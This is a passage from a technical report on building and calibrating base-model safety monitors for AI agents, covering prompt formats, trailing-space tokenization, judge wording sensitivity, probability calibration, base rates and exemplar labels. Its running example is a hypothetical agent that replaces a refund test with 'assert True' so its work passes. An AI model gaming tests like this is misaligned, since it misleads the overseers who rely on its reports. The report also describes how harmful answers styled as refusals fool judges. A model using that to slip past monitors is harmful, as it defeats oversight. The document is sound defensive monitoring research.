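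The models often contained the information needed for a correct answer even when the prompt failed to elicit it. Pecher and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activations, and those using the middle layers did well with either kind of prompt. Accuracy fell in the last layers, where the model is preparing its next word. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which a zero-shot prompt doesn't include. Still, the result fits the idea that a poor format mostly interferes with expressing a judgement, and less with the processing behind it.

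### A space at the end of the prompt

A trailing space can also make a frame go wrong. In a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simpler methods with the training method that Wen and colleagues had proposed, and noticed that the original prompts ended in a space. After the zero-shot prompts, the most likely next tokens were mostly numbers rather than True and False, as they should have been. They give the example that "The capital of France is" leads to Paris, whereas the same words followed by a space lead to something like "1300KM from Spain".

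The cause is how tokenizers treat spaces. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) explains that tokenizers conventionally split text just before each space, so a token can begin with a space but not end with one. " True" with a leading space is therefore a single token, different from "True". If the prompt already ends in a space, that space becomes its own token. A lone space token rarely precedes an ordinary word in the training data, because the tokenizer joins the two. The lone space is therefore strong evidence that no ordinary word comes next. In Llama's training text, numbers are the main exception.

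Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) give an example with GPT-2 in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gave " one" a probability of 0.98. When a space was added to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model's top continuation became "ills of the world are seen".

Shrivastava and colleagues report that removing the space improved performance on the judgement tasks a little with zero-shot prompts, and more with prompts that included randomly labelled exemplars. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, their zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, against about 65% in the original study. They aren't sure why, but suspect the prompt format was part of the reason. Wen and colleagues' base-model scores are therefore probably somewhat too low, although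 the stray space doesn't explain most of the gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with good labels.

Leaving off the final space avoids the problem in ordinary English. The monitor should then read the probability of " Yes", with its leading space. Logs and code are harder, because tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks. For six of the seven tokenizers Xu and colleagues examined, 50% to 68% of the boundaries after punctuation in code fell inside a longer token. The log above, for example, ends in `severity=`. If most logs in the training data put the value in quotation marks, the model may have learned `="` as one token, and the prompt would split it.

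Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. They asked models to repeat a text and supplied the start of the repetition. Accuracy was 60 to 95 percentage points lower when the supplied part ended mid-token, and larger models did no better. A common fix, called token healing, deletes the prompt's last token and requires the next one to begin with the deleted characters. It gave mixed results, but a method that considers every possible way of dividing the text into tokens restored accuracy to 100%.

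### What rewording does to chat-model judges

Most recent studies of how to word judges' prompts use chat models. Their results may not carry over to base models, because post-training teaches a model to respond to a request however it is phrased. They do show that rewording can matter a good deal even after this training.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much format matters for safety verdicts. One chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 prompts. The prompts shared a definition of harm but differed in whether the judge assessed each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert identity. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

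The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from the wording. Averaged over the six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 13.4 points across all 12 prompts, and 10.8 points between wordings meant to be equivalent. Changing the structure or the identity moved the average rate by only two or three points. Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so nobody knows which prompt was the most accurate. A single audit-log prompt and a single exam prompt could therefore easily give different results for reasons unrelated to their formats.

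*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) contains the items most like the refund case. Its judges read an agent's actions together with a written safety policy. Rewriting the policy in ways that human annotators confirmed kept its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed when an identical prompt was rerun. Three of the four main judges were most sensitive to moving the exceptions into their own section at the start. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one should change verdicts, and it changed 32% to 71% of them, almost all from unsafe to safe. The judges therefore do use the policy, and a frame that includes one should state how strict it is meant to be.

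The wording of a policy can also make a judge less likely to be fooled by a harmful answer that is made to look safe. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that one chat model's verdicts flipped 19.9% of the time when a harmful answer opened with a refusal, but only 1.7% of the time when the prompt told it to ignore tone and grade the actionable content.

A larger study asked about judgement in general. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 chat-model judges 880 items in pairs of differently worded prompts. They also repeated a prompt unchanged, because a judge that disagrees with itself anyway will seem sensitive to wording. Their measure is

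cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts.

The average drop was 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence, 0.057 for judging whether a statement is factual, 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage, and 0.045 for choosing the better response. Coherence was the only task with a five-point scale. Reducing its ratings to high or low shrank the drop to 0.074, so most of the extra instability came from having more answers to choose between. If base models behave similarly, this is a reason against using marks out of five and severity fields with many levels.

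The wording of a question can push verdicts in a particular direction, as well as make them unstable. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked three small chat models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Some prompts emphasised one of these relations. With a prompt about contradiction, Qwen3-4B recognised 97% of the contradictions, up from 81%, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. A prompt about uncertainty raised its recognition of the "neither" cases from 89% to 97%, but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75% because it also labelled many of the other pairs "neither".

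The question "Does the above record contain an unsafe change?" could have the same effect. It may help the model notice the missing check in the refund edit, or it may make every edit look suspicious. Testing it only on bad edits would not distinguish between the two.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a transcript, an audit log and a marked exam on the same safety items with a base model. There is some reason to expect large differences between formats. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same financial advice into a prompt in eight formats and measured how often the model then gave misaligned answers of its own. The rate was 37.5% after question-and-answer pairs and zero after neutral documents. This is only indirect evidence about safety judgements, because the experiment measured the model's own behaviour rather than its verdicts on someone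 else's.

The experiment would take little compute. A reasonable start would be 500 records from the two public sets of agent records with human safety labels that Weng and colleagues used. It should also include matched pairs such as the refund edit and the genuine repair of a faulty test. Each format would need about ten wordings, so that differences between formats aren't confused with the kind of variation Zhang found. Every item should appear in every format and wording. *JudgeSense* showed each item in only one pair of wordings, so its results don't show which wordings are better. Five formats, ten wordings and 500 records come to 25,000 single-verdict predictions per model.

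The experiment needs to separate the effect of the verdict words from that of the format, because a log that ends in "none" and an exam that ends in "fail" differ in wording as well as layout. Half of the experiment could use Yes and No in every format, with a final line such as "Unsafe change (Yes/No):", and the other half could use each format's usual verdict words. Testing each base model alongside its post-trained version would show whether the chat-model results above apply to both.

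AUROC would be the main measure. If the log ranked the items badly, the likely cause would be that software fills in severity in a rule-like way. If the exam gave honest but clumsy repairs similar scores to the refund edit, it would be measuring competence instead of safety. If results varied as much between wordings of one format as between formats, trying several versions of a transcript or an exam would matter more than choosing between the two.

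## How is a verdict read from token probabilities and calibrated?

The prompts in the previous section all stop just before the verdict, so a monitor has to turn the model's probabilities for tens of thousands of possible next tokens into one score. Calculating the score is simple, but it's harder to know whether three in ten items with a score of 0.30 are unsafe.

### From probabilities to a score

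Suppose a base model reads the refund case in the question-and-answer format, which ends in "Answer:", and gives " Yes" a probability of 0.12 and " No" a probability of 0.28. (The numbers for the refund case in this section are invented.) The remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens. The monitor normalises over the two verdict tokens, as Schick and colleagues did with GPT-2:

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30.

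It then takes the log-odds:

s = ln p(Yes) − ln p(No) = ln(0.12 / 0.28) = −0.85.

A score of 0 means the two verdicts are equally likely, and a positive score means "unsafe" is more likely. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score back into a probability. The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0, the refund edit passes.

Recording only the word the model writes as its verdict would lose information. Items that score 0.30 and 0.02 would both usually get "No", although the first deserves a closer look.

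The same applies to verdicts on a scale, such as the examiner's mark out of five. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to marks of 0, 1 and 2 for one script, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for another. The most likely mark is 1 for both, but the average marks are 0.8 and 1.2. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested chat-model judges with such averages over a finer scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the rate at which its scores contradicted its own head-to-head comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

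### Probability that goes to other words

A reviewer who objects to the refund edit might write "Yes", "YES", "Definitely" or "It does". If "Yes" is the verdict token, the other answers take probability away from it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gave the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. The effect can be large. One question in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) asked how to describe someone who had practised for months before a driving test. The listed answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04, and the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94.

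Normalising doesn't correct the score if one verdict loses a larger share of its probability to other wordings than the other does. Suppose that 0.10 of the missing probability in the refund case went to "Definitely" and 0.02 to "Nope". Counting those words would bring the totals to 0.22 for yes and 0.30 for no, and raise the score from 0.30 to 0.42. A monitor can add up the obvious variants, but no list of them will be complete.

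Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that synonyms can't change which answer wins if the leak, meaning the probability outside the listed answers, is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left, and "puddle" would lose even if it got all of it. The refund case doesn't meet this condition, because 0.60 is left over and the gap is only 0.16.

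The usual remedy is to list the verdicts and give each one a letter:

```
Question: Does the above record contain an unsafe change?
Choices:
(A) Yes
(B) No
Answer:
```

The monitor then reads the probabilities of " A" and " B". Each letter is a single token with few synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, three of them base models, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. With lettered options and one example, nearly all the probability went to the letters. Most of the effect came from showing the model the options. In zero-shot prompts on the MMLU exam, showing the options raised their total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about three more points, but did far more for accuracy.

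But concentrating the probability on the options didn't always make the answers better. Two of the base models, a small GPT-3 and OPT 30B, were most accurate when given a bare question without options, even though that prompt put the least probability on the permitted answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise against listing the options for base models. In contrast, Pecher and colleagues' newer Llama base models were more accurate wherever the labels were more probable. Newer models may be better at connecting a letter with the option beside it. The tasks also differed, because Pecher and colleagues used the same few labels for every item in a task. Anyone building a monitor should try both versions, and should also swap the letters in case the model favours A whatever it stands for.

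The stray-space problem from the previous section affects calibration as well as accuracy. *Mind the Gap* compared reading the probability of "A" after a separate space token with reading " A" as one token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports its results as expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

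On MMLU, reading the answer letter and the space before it as one token cut calibration error from 2.6% to 0.5% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 7.4% to 1.7% for the smallest Gemma 3. The wrong choice of token can therefore make a base model look several times worse calibrated than it is.

### Subtracting what the frame says about an empty item

In the refund case, "No" may have won only because it is the commoner answer after this kind of question. One way to find out is to run the same frame with the record left blank. Suppose the model now gives "Yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.40, a log-odds of ln(0.10 / 0.40) = −1.39. The frame leaned towards "No" before the model had read anything, and the refund record moved the score towards "Yes":

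−0.85 − (−1.39) = +0.54, or a probability of 0.63.

This correction, which flips the verdict, is called contextual calibration. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Calibrate Before Use* after noticing that GPT-3, given one negative and one positive exemplar, assigned a 61.8% probability to "N/A" being a positive review. Their method divides each label's probability by its probability for a content-free input and picks the label with the larger quotient. For two labels, this is the same as the subtraction above. In practice, they averaged over three content-free inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

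Part of the lean comes from the exemplars, which the next section covers, and part comes from how common the label words are. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found that the lean is usually a simple shift in all the scores. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive at a threshold of 0.5, but it had separated them well enough that a threshold of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

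With no exemplars, the correction raised accuracy on film reviews from 57% to 71% for a GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 72% to 76% for the largest GPT-3. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 58% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gain also depended on the choice of blank. With one exemplar, accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the blank, to 74.2% with "N/A", and to about 79% with strings of random letters.

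Holtzman and colleagues proposed almost the same correction to address the problem of synonyms. They divide each answer's probability given the question by its probability given only the task's setting. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this correction always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, and generally reduced it for the strongest post-trained models.

Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, and they warn that this differs from statistical calibration. The 0.63 in the refund case therefore doesn't mean that 63% of such edits are unsafe. If a monitor uses a single frame, contextual calibration subtracts the same number from every score. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the correction amounts to choosing a threshold without labels.

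A further difficulty with safety tasks is that a blank item isn't neutral. An empty record contains no unsafe change, so "No" is the right answer, and subtracting the blank's score removes some good judgement along with the bias. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured this in nine guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to flag harmful requests and responses. Given a request containing only a single space, WildGuard was 99.5% confident that it was safe. Correcting for that adds 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every request, so one that WildGuard considered 99% safe would come out as 67% likely to be harmful. On average over seven sets of requests, the correction raised WildGuard's calibration error from 14% to 24%. Llama Guard 2 was almost as confident about the blank, yet the correction slightly improved its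 average error. For responses, where there is more text to leave out, the correction worsened calibration in seven of the nine guards.

Whoever writes the blank also has to decide what to remove. When Liu and colleagues kept the user's request and blanked only the response, Llama Guard 3 assigned the blank response a 63% probability of being safe after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones. A blank version of the refund case could keep the request to fix the test and remove only the agent's edit, which might change the correction considerably.

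Batch calibration uses a batch of real, unlabelled items instead of blanks, and subtracts the log-odds of their average verdict. This works best if the batch contains similar numbers of safe and unsafe items. Almost all the actions in an agent's ordinary log are safe, so subtracting their average would move the probability for a typical safe action to about 0.5. In Liu and colleagues' tests on requests, batch calibration increased the average error of all six guards. They suspect that the mix of safe and harmful items in the test sets caused this.

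### Fitting the correction to labelled items

With labelled items, a developer can fit the correction instead of guessing it. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by one number, T. For example, a T of 2.5 cuts the log-odds of a 0.95 probability from 2.94 to 1.18, which lowers the probability to 0.76. A T above 1 corrects overconfidence by moving probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 corrects underconfidence by moving them away from it. The developer chooses the T that minimises the average of −log p(correct label), which is the pre-training loss applied to verdicts.

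Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't repair a lean towards one verdict. A logistic curve, also known as Platt scaling, can correct both problems:

corrected log-odds = a × s + c.

Suppose the labelled items give a = 0.6 and c = −1.0. The refund edit's raw score of −0.85 then becomes −1.51, or 0.18. The other methods fix one or both of these two numbers in advance:

| Method | a | c | What it needs |
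|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 1 | Minus the score of a blank item | One or more blank runs per frame |
| Batch calibration | 1 | Minus the log-odds of the average verdict | Unlabelled items, ideally balanced |
| Temperature scaling | 1/T | 0 | Labelled items |
| Logistic curve | Fitted | Fitted | Labelled items, including enough unsafe ones |

Fitting two numbers takes far fewer labels than training a detector, but the labelled items should resemble the ones the monitor will face. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. This temperature lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, usually by two or three points, but raised it for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. Every method in the table needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

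### What Anthropic found in 2022

In an early study of calibration, Jiang and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and concluded that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. In one example, a version of T5 assigned a probability of about 1 to the answer that oxygen and sugar are the products of respiration, when the correct answer was photosynthesis. Temperature scaling improved calibration across their tests.

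Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and four other benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions). Each question labelled its options with letters, and the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each letter.

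In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on benchmarks where they often got the answer wrong. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included five examples. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, in which the model writes out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial for the model to see the options first, because otherwise the same answer could be worded as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

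A monitor usually has one item to judge and no alternatives to compare it with. The nearest test used a True/False format, which gave a question and a proposed answer and continued:

```
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researchers took each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong one, so half of the proposed answers were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1.

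They then gave the models a harder task, judging answers that the models had written themselves to trivia questions, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming tasks. Without exemplars, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. Adding exemplars improved the calibration more than the AUROC, so they seem to have corrected a and c in the logistic curve more than they improved the model's judgement. Showing the model several other answers it had written to the same question clearly helped with short answers, but helped less with code and worked solutions, which are more like an agent's work. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, so a monitor that uses this method may find it harder to detect mistakes by a more capable agent.

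Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Twenty exemplars didn't solve the problem. A monitor's form could have the same problem. If it lists "(A) removed a check", "(B) leaked a password" and "(C) none of the above", the right answer is nearly always C, and a model that avoids C will raise false alarms. Asking a separate Yes/No question for each kind of violation is safer.

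Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on an Anthropic model post-trained to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. Post-training had apparently made the model overconfident while leaving its probabilities informative. They cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

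### Base and post-trained models since 2025

In recent tests, post-training has consistently harmed calibration, and adjusting the temperature cannot fix all of the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated two causes by comparing six model pairs. On average, instruction tuning raised the calibration error on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points, and wrapping the prompt in the chat format added another 2.7.

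Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the True/False test on each of the four options of every question. The table adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not). Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat | Brier score, base | Brier score, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
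| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

The base model has the lower calibration error in every pair, but the Brier scores make this less impressive. One option in four is correct, so a program that gave every option a probability of 25% would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875. The smallest Gemma base model had the lowest calibration error in the table, but its Brier score was 0.188, so its probabilities contained almost no information about which option was correct. A monitor needs to be both well calibrated and informative, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama was.

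The chat version of the small Gemma has the opposite problem. An error of 0.65 is only possible if it scored most of the wrong answers as more likely true than false. Temperature scaling could lower those scores only to 0.5, which is twice the correct rate, so this model would also need the constant c. The fix that worked for Anthropic in 2022 may not work for every modern chat model.

Reading confidence from the verdict token's probability generally worked better than asking the model to state its confidence in words or percentages. For the largest Gemma base model, the error was 0.04 using the token probability and 0.52 using a stated percentage.

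A chat model's overconfidence depends partly on whether the answer it is judging appears to be its own. On the True/False test, the six chat models rated an answer, on average, 16 percentage points more likely to be true when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. For GPT-5.2, the gap was about eight points. A developer who uses a chat model as a monitor should therefore put the agent's work in the user's message.

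*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains how the pre-training loss pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% of its answers are right. Its average loss on whether the answer is right is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pre-training should produce such a simple improvement, as long as the model can estimate its confidence in advance. Preference training doesn't push the model towards calibration in this way. The results of more than 650 evaluations are consistent with this account. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size. In a comparison of three related models, the base model and its instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than the version with preference training. Reasoning before the answer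 often spoiled calibration on maths problems, as a later section discusses.

The argument depends on the test questions resembling the training text. That is a reasonable assumption for trivia and school maths, but few web pages show an agent's action log followed by a verdict on its safety. A base model may therefore be well calibrated on MMLU but poorly calibrated on the refund case, and checking this requires labelled safety items.

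Other comparisons also favour base models. In *Mind the Gap*, the calibration error on MMLU was 0.5% for the Mistral 7B base model and 12% for its chat version. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than its base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and so reward confident guessing. None of these results concern safety verdicts by base models. Their error figures also aren't directly comparable, because some count only the top answer and others count every option.

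### Good ranking with bad probabilities

A monitor can rank items well and still give misleading probabilities. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its predictions for arithmetic problems had an AUROC of 0.93 but a Brier score of 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.99 and lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The ranking carried over from trivia to arithmetic far better than the probabilities did, so a curve fitted on one kind of item may mislead on another.

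Whether calibration matters depends on how people use the score. A team that has time to check 50 actions a day can check the 50 with the highest scores, so it needs only the ranking. A team that weighs the effort of a check against the harm of a miss needs calibrated probabilities.

### When unsafe items are rare

Take the opening section's agent again, with ten unsafe actions among 10,000. Even a monitor that catches 80% of the unsafe actions and raises false alarms on only 2% of the safe ones will flag

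10 × 0.80 + 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 8 + 200 = 208 actions.

Only eight of the 208 flags, about 4%, are real cases. Even though the monitor's performance figures look good, someone checking its flags would find 25 false alarms for each unsafe action.

Log-odds show how the rate enters the calculation. In a balanced test set, or a prompt with as many unsafe exemplars as safe ones, half of the items are unsafe and the starting log-odds are 0. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, they are

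ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.9.

A score calibrated on balanced data therefore has to drop by 6.9 in log-odds to be calibrated for the real log. A balanced score of 0.99 falls to 0.09, and a balanced score of 0.999 falls to even odds. The same rule applies to the 208 flags. A flag is 40 times as likely for an unsafe action as for a safe one (80% against 2%), which adds ln 40 = 3.7 to the log-odds. Adding this to −6.9 gives −3.2, which is again about 4%.

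A low probability can still justify a check. If missing an unsafe edit is as bad as making 500 needless checks, any edit whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/501, or 0.2%, is worth checking. If the refund edit's 0.63 were correctly calibrated on balanced data, its probability in the real log would be 0.17%, just too low to justify a check.

The shift of 6.9 is safe to apply only to scores calibrated on balanced, labelled items. A base model's raw score already reflects how often objections appear in documents of that kind, so subtracting 6.9 could correct for rarity twice. The calculation also assumes that the safe items in the test set resemble those in the log. Test sets often contain tricky safe items, such as the repair of a faulty test, while real logs are mostly routine, so the false alarm rate can also differ between the two. Measuring that rate takes many safe examples. With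 only 500, a single false alarm amounts to 0.2%, which would mean 20 flags in a log of 10,000 actions.

### Calibrated to reviewers

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". The two mostly coincide for trivia but can differ in a safety review.

Suppose reviewers reject 30 of every 100 edits that resemble the refund case, but 60 of the 100 later give customers wrong refunds. A model that scores these edits at 0.30 is perfectly calibrated to reviewers, but its score is half the actual rate of harm. Fitting a logistic curve won't reveal the gap if the labels come from the same sort of reviewer, because 0.30 will match those labels.

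The labels would have to come from what happened afterwards, such as incident reports or refunds that went wrong. Harm can take months to appear, and some of it is never traced back to the edit. A developer can also plant unsafe edits in ordinary work, so the right verdict is known in advance. The planted edits need to resemble the unsafe edits agents really make, or the curve will be calibrated to the developer's idea of sabotage.

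## Which worked examples belong in the prompt, and do their labels matter?

An exemplar shows the model an item together with its verdict. A prompt for the refund case might begin with two of them:

```
Change: deleted the login test after it failed twice.
Unsafe change (Yes/No): Yes

Change: renamed a variable in the tax module.
Unsafe change (Yes/No): No

Change: replaced assert refund_total(order) == 40 with assert True.
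Unsafe change (Yes/No):
```

The model can learn from these exemplars that a verdict follows each change, that the verdict is always Yes or No, that the two are about equally common, and that the items are short notes about code changes. It may also pick up a rule, perhaps that removing a check is unsafe. Only the rule depends on correct labels, because swapping the Yes and the No would leave everything else the same.

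### The random-label puzzle

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the labels on exemplars matter. It used five base models, the largest of them GPT-3, and one model with extra training in learning from exemplars. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech, and each prompt had 16 exemplars. Exemplars labelled with the dataset's reference answers generally gave much better results than no exemplars. Replacing every label with a random one lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks.

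Other changes to the exemplars lowered scores more. Replacing the items with sentences from an unrelated collection usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Exemplars that contained only items or only labels helped little or not at all.

Min and colleagues' explanation is that the model already learned in pre-training how, say, a glowing review relates to the word "positive", so the examples only need to indicate the task. Reynolds and McDonell had made a similar argument about translation and concluded that examples were unnecessary. Min and colleagues disagree with that conclusion because they consider examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to specify a task.

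When they predicted labels directly, three of the base models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. Wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy on those datasets, which may explain part of the result.

### Where wrong labels do harm

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) supports this suspicion. It examines 17 classification datasets individually, whereas the earlier study mostly reported averages. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 percentage points for each percentage-point drop in the share of correct labels. At that rate, random labels on a yes-or-no task, which are right half the time, would lower accuracy by about 15 points. Labels made little difference mostly on tasks the models could barely do. At the other extreme, on one hate speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, differed by as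 much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Contextual calibration, described in the previous section, made the models less sensitive to wrong labels and generally more accurate.

Accuracy can also understate the harm done by wrong labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct and randomised labels over hundreds of sets of exemplars. When a model did better than chance with correct labels, randomising them usually made it significantly worse, and the difference was clearer in the model's probabilities than in its accuracy. Since a monitor's score comes from those probabilities, bad labels can make the score less reliable even when few verdicts change.

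Large base models are the most responsive to labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the example labels on six tasks, including hate speech detection. A model that follows the reversed labels should score below 50%. GPT-3 models of every size dropped only to about chance. Google's PaLM base models dropped as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched reversed labels on about 52% of film reviews, which is also close to chance.

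A large base model is therefore probably better than its chat version at learning an unusual rule, such as "an agent may repair a faulty test only if its report mentions the repair". Careless labels will also mislead the base model more.

Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, ran one of the few direct tests of base models on something like a safety task. After every label was flipped, the models still gave the right answer more than a third of the time, and the researchers describe them as robust to noisy labels for that reason. But guessing is right half the time on a task with two possible answers, so if accuracy was only a little above a third, the flipped labels did considerable harm.

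### Random labels on judgement tasks

In the most relevant recent tests, Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 base models the tasks from Wen and colleagues' study and randomly labelled half of the exemplars True and half False. They report that two such exemplars closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between zero-shot prompts and many-shot prompts with golden labels.

The value of correct labels depended on the task. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, one randomly labelled example scored within a point of few-shot prompts with correct labels, apparently because it only had to show the model what to do. For checking maths solutions, randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, but it levelled off near 61%. With correct labels, accuracy kept improving up to 16 examples and reached about 68%. When guessing which of two blog posts a man had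 written, the model did significantly worse with randomly labelled examples than with none.

A safety review could resemble any of these tasks. Most people would call the refund edit bad, and a base model may need little more than a reminder of the format to label it that way. Whether an agent may repair a faulty test without asking depends on company policy, which the model can learn only from correct labels or a written rule.

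### Using the model's own verdicts

A team that monitors agents may have thousands of records but hardly any labels, and bootstrapping lets the model supply the labels. In the version that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, the base model first judges a batch of items zero-shot. Some of these items, labelled with the model's verdicts, become the exemplars in eight-shot prompts, where half the labels are True and half are False. The model uses these prompts to judge a new batch, which then supplies the exemplars for a 128-exemplar prompt.

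Accuracy on truthfulness rose with each round. Accuracy on maths improved little until the second round, and accuracy on helpfulness had little room to improve because it was already high with random labels. Further rounds or more exemplars added one or two points at most. Keeping only the model's most confident verdicts made little difference when there was more than one round.

A check for contradictions helped more. If two solutions to a maths problem reach different answers, they can't both be right, so the researchers accepted the one the model rated higher and marked the other False. Bootstrapping with this check recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

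Bootstrapping can work from poor first verdicts because even random labels convey the task, and each round of better verdicts makes the next prompt more informative. But it can also reinforce a consistent mistake. If a model labels any change safe when the tests pass, the refund edit will enter the next prompt labelled "safe", and the model will then be more likely to call similar edits safe. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail wherever a common human belief is wrong. Their datasets also favoured the method, because the labels were balanced and there were no distracting features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results without those advantages.

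### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues had earlier proposed a more elaborate way to produce labels, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the base model, without using any reference answers. Wen and colleagues score each candidate set as

score = α × Σ log p(label of item i | item i and all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions.

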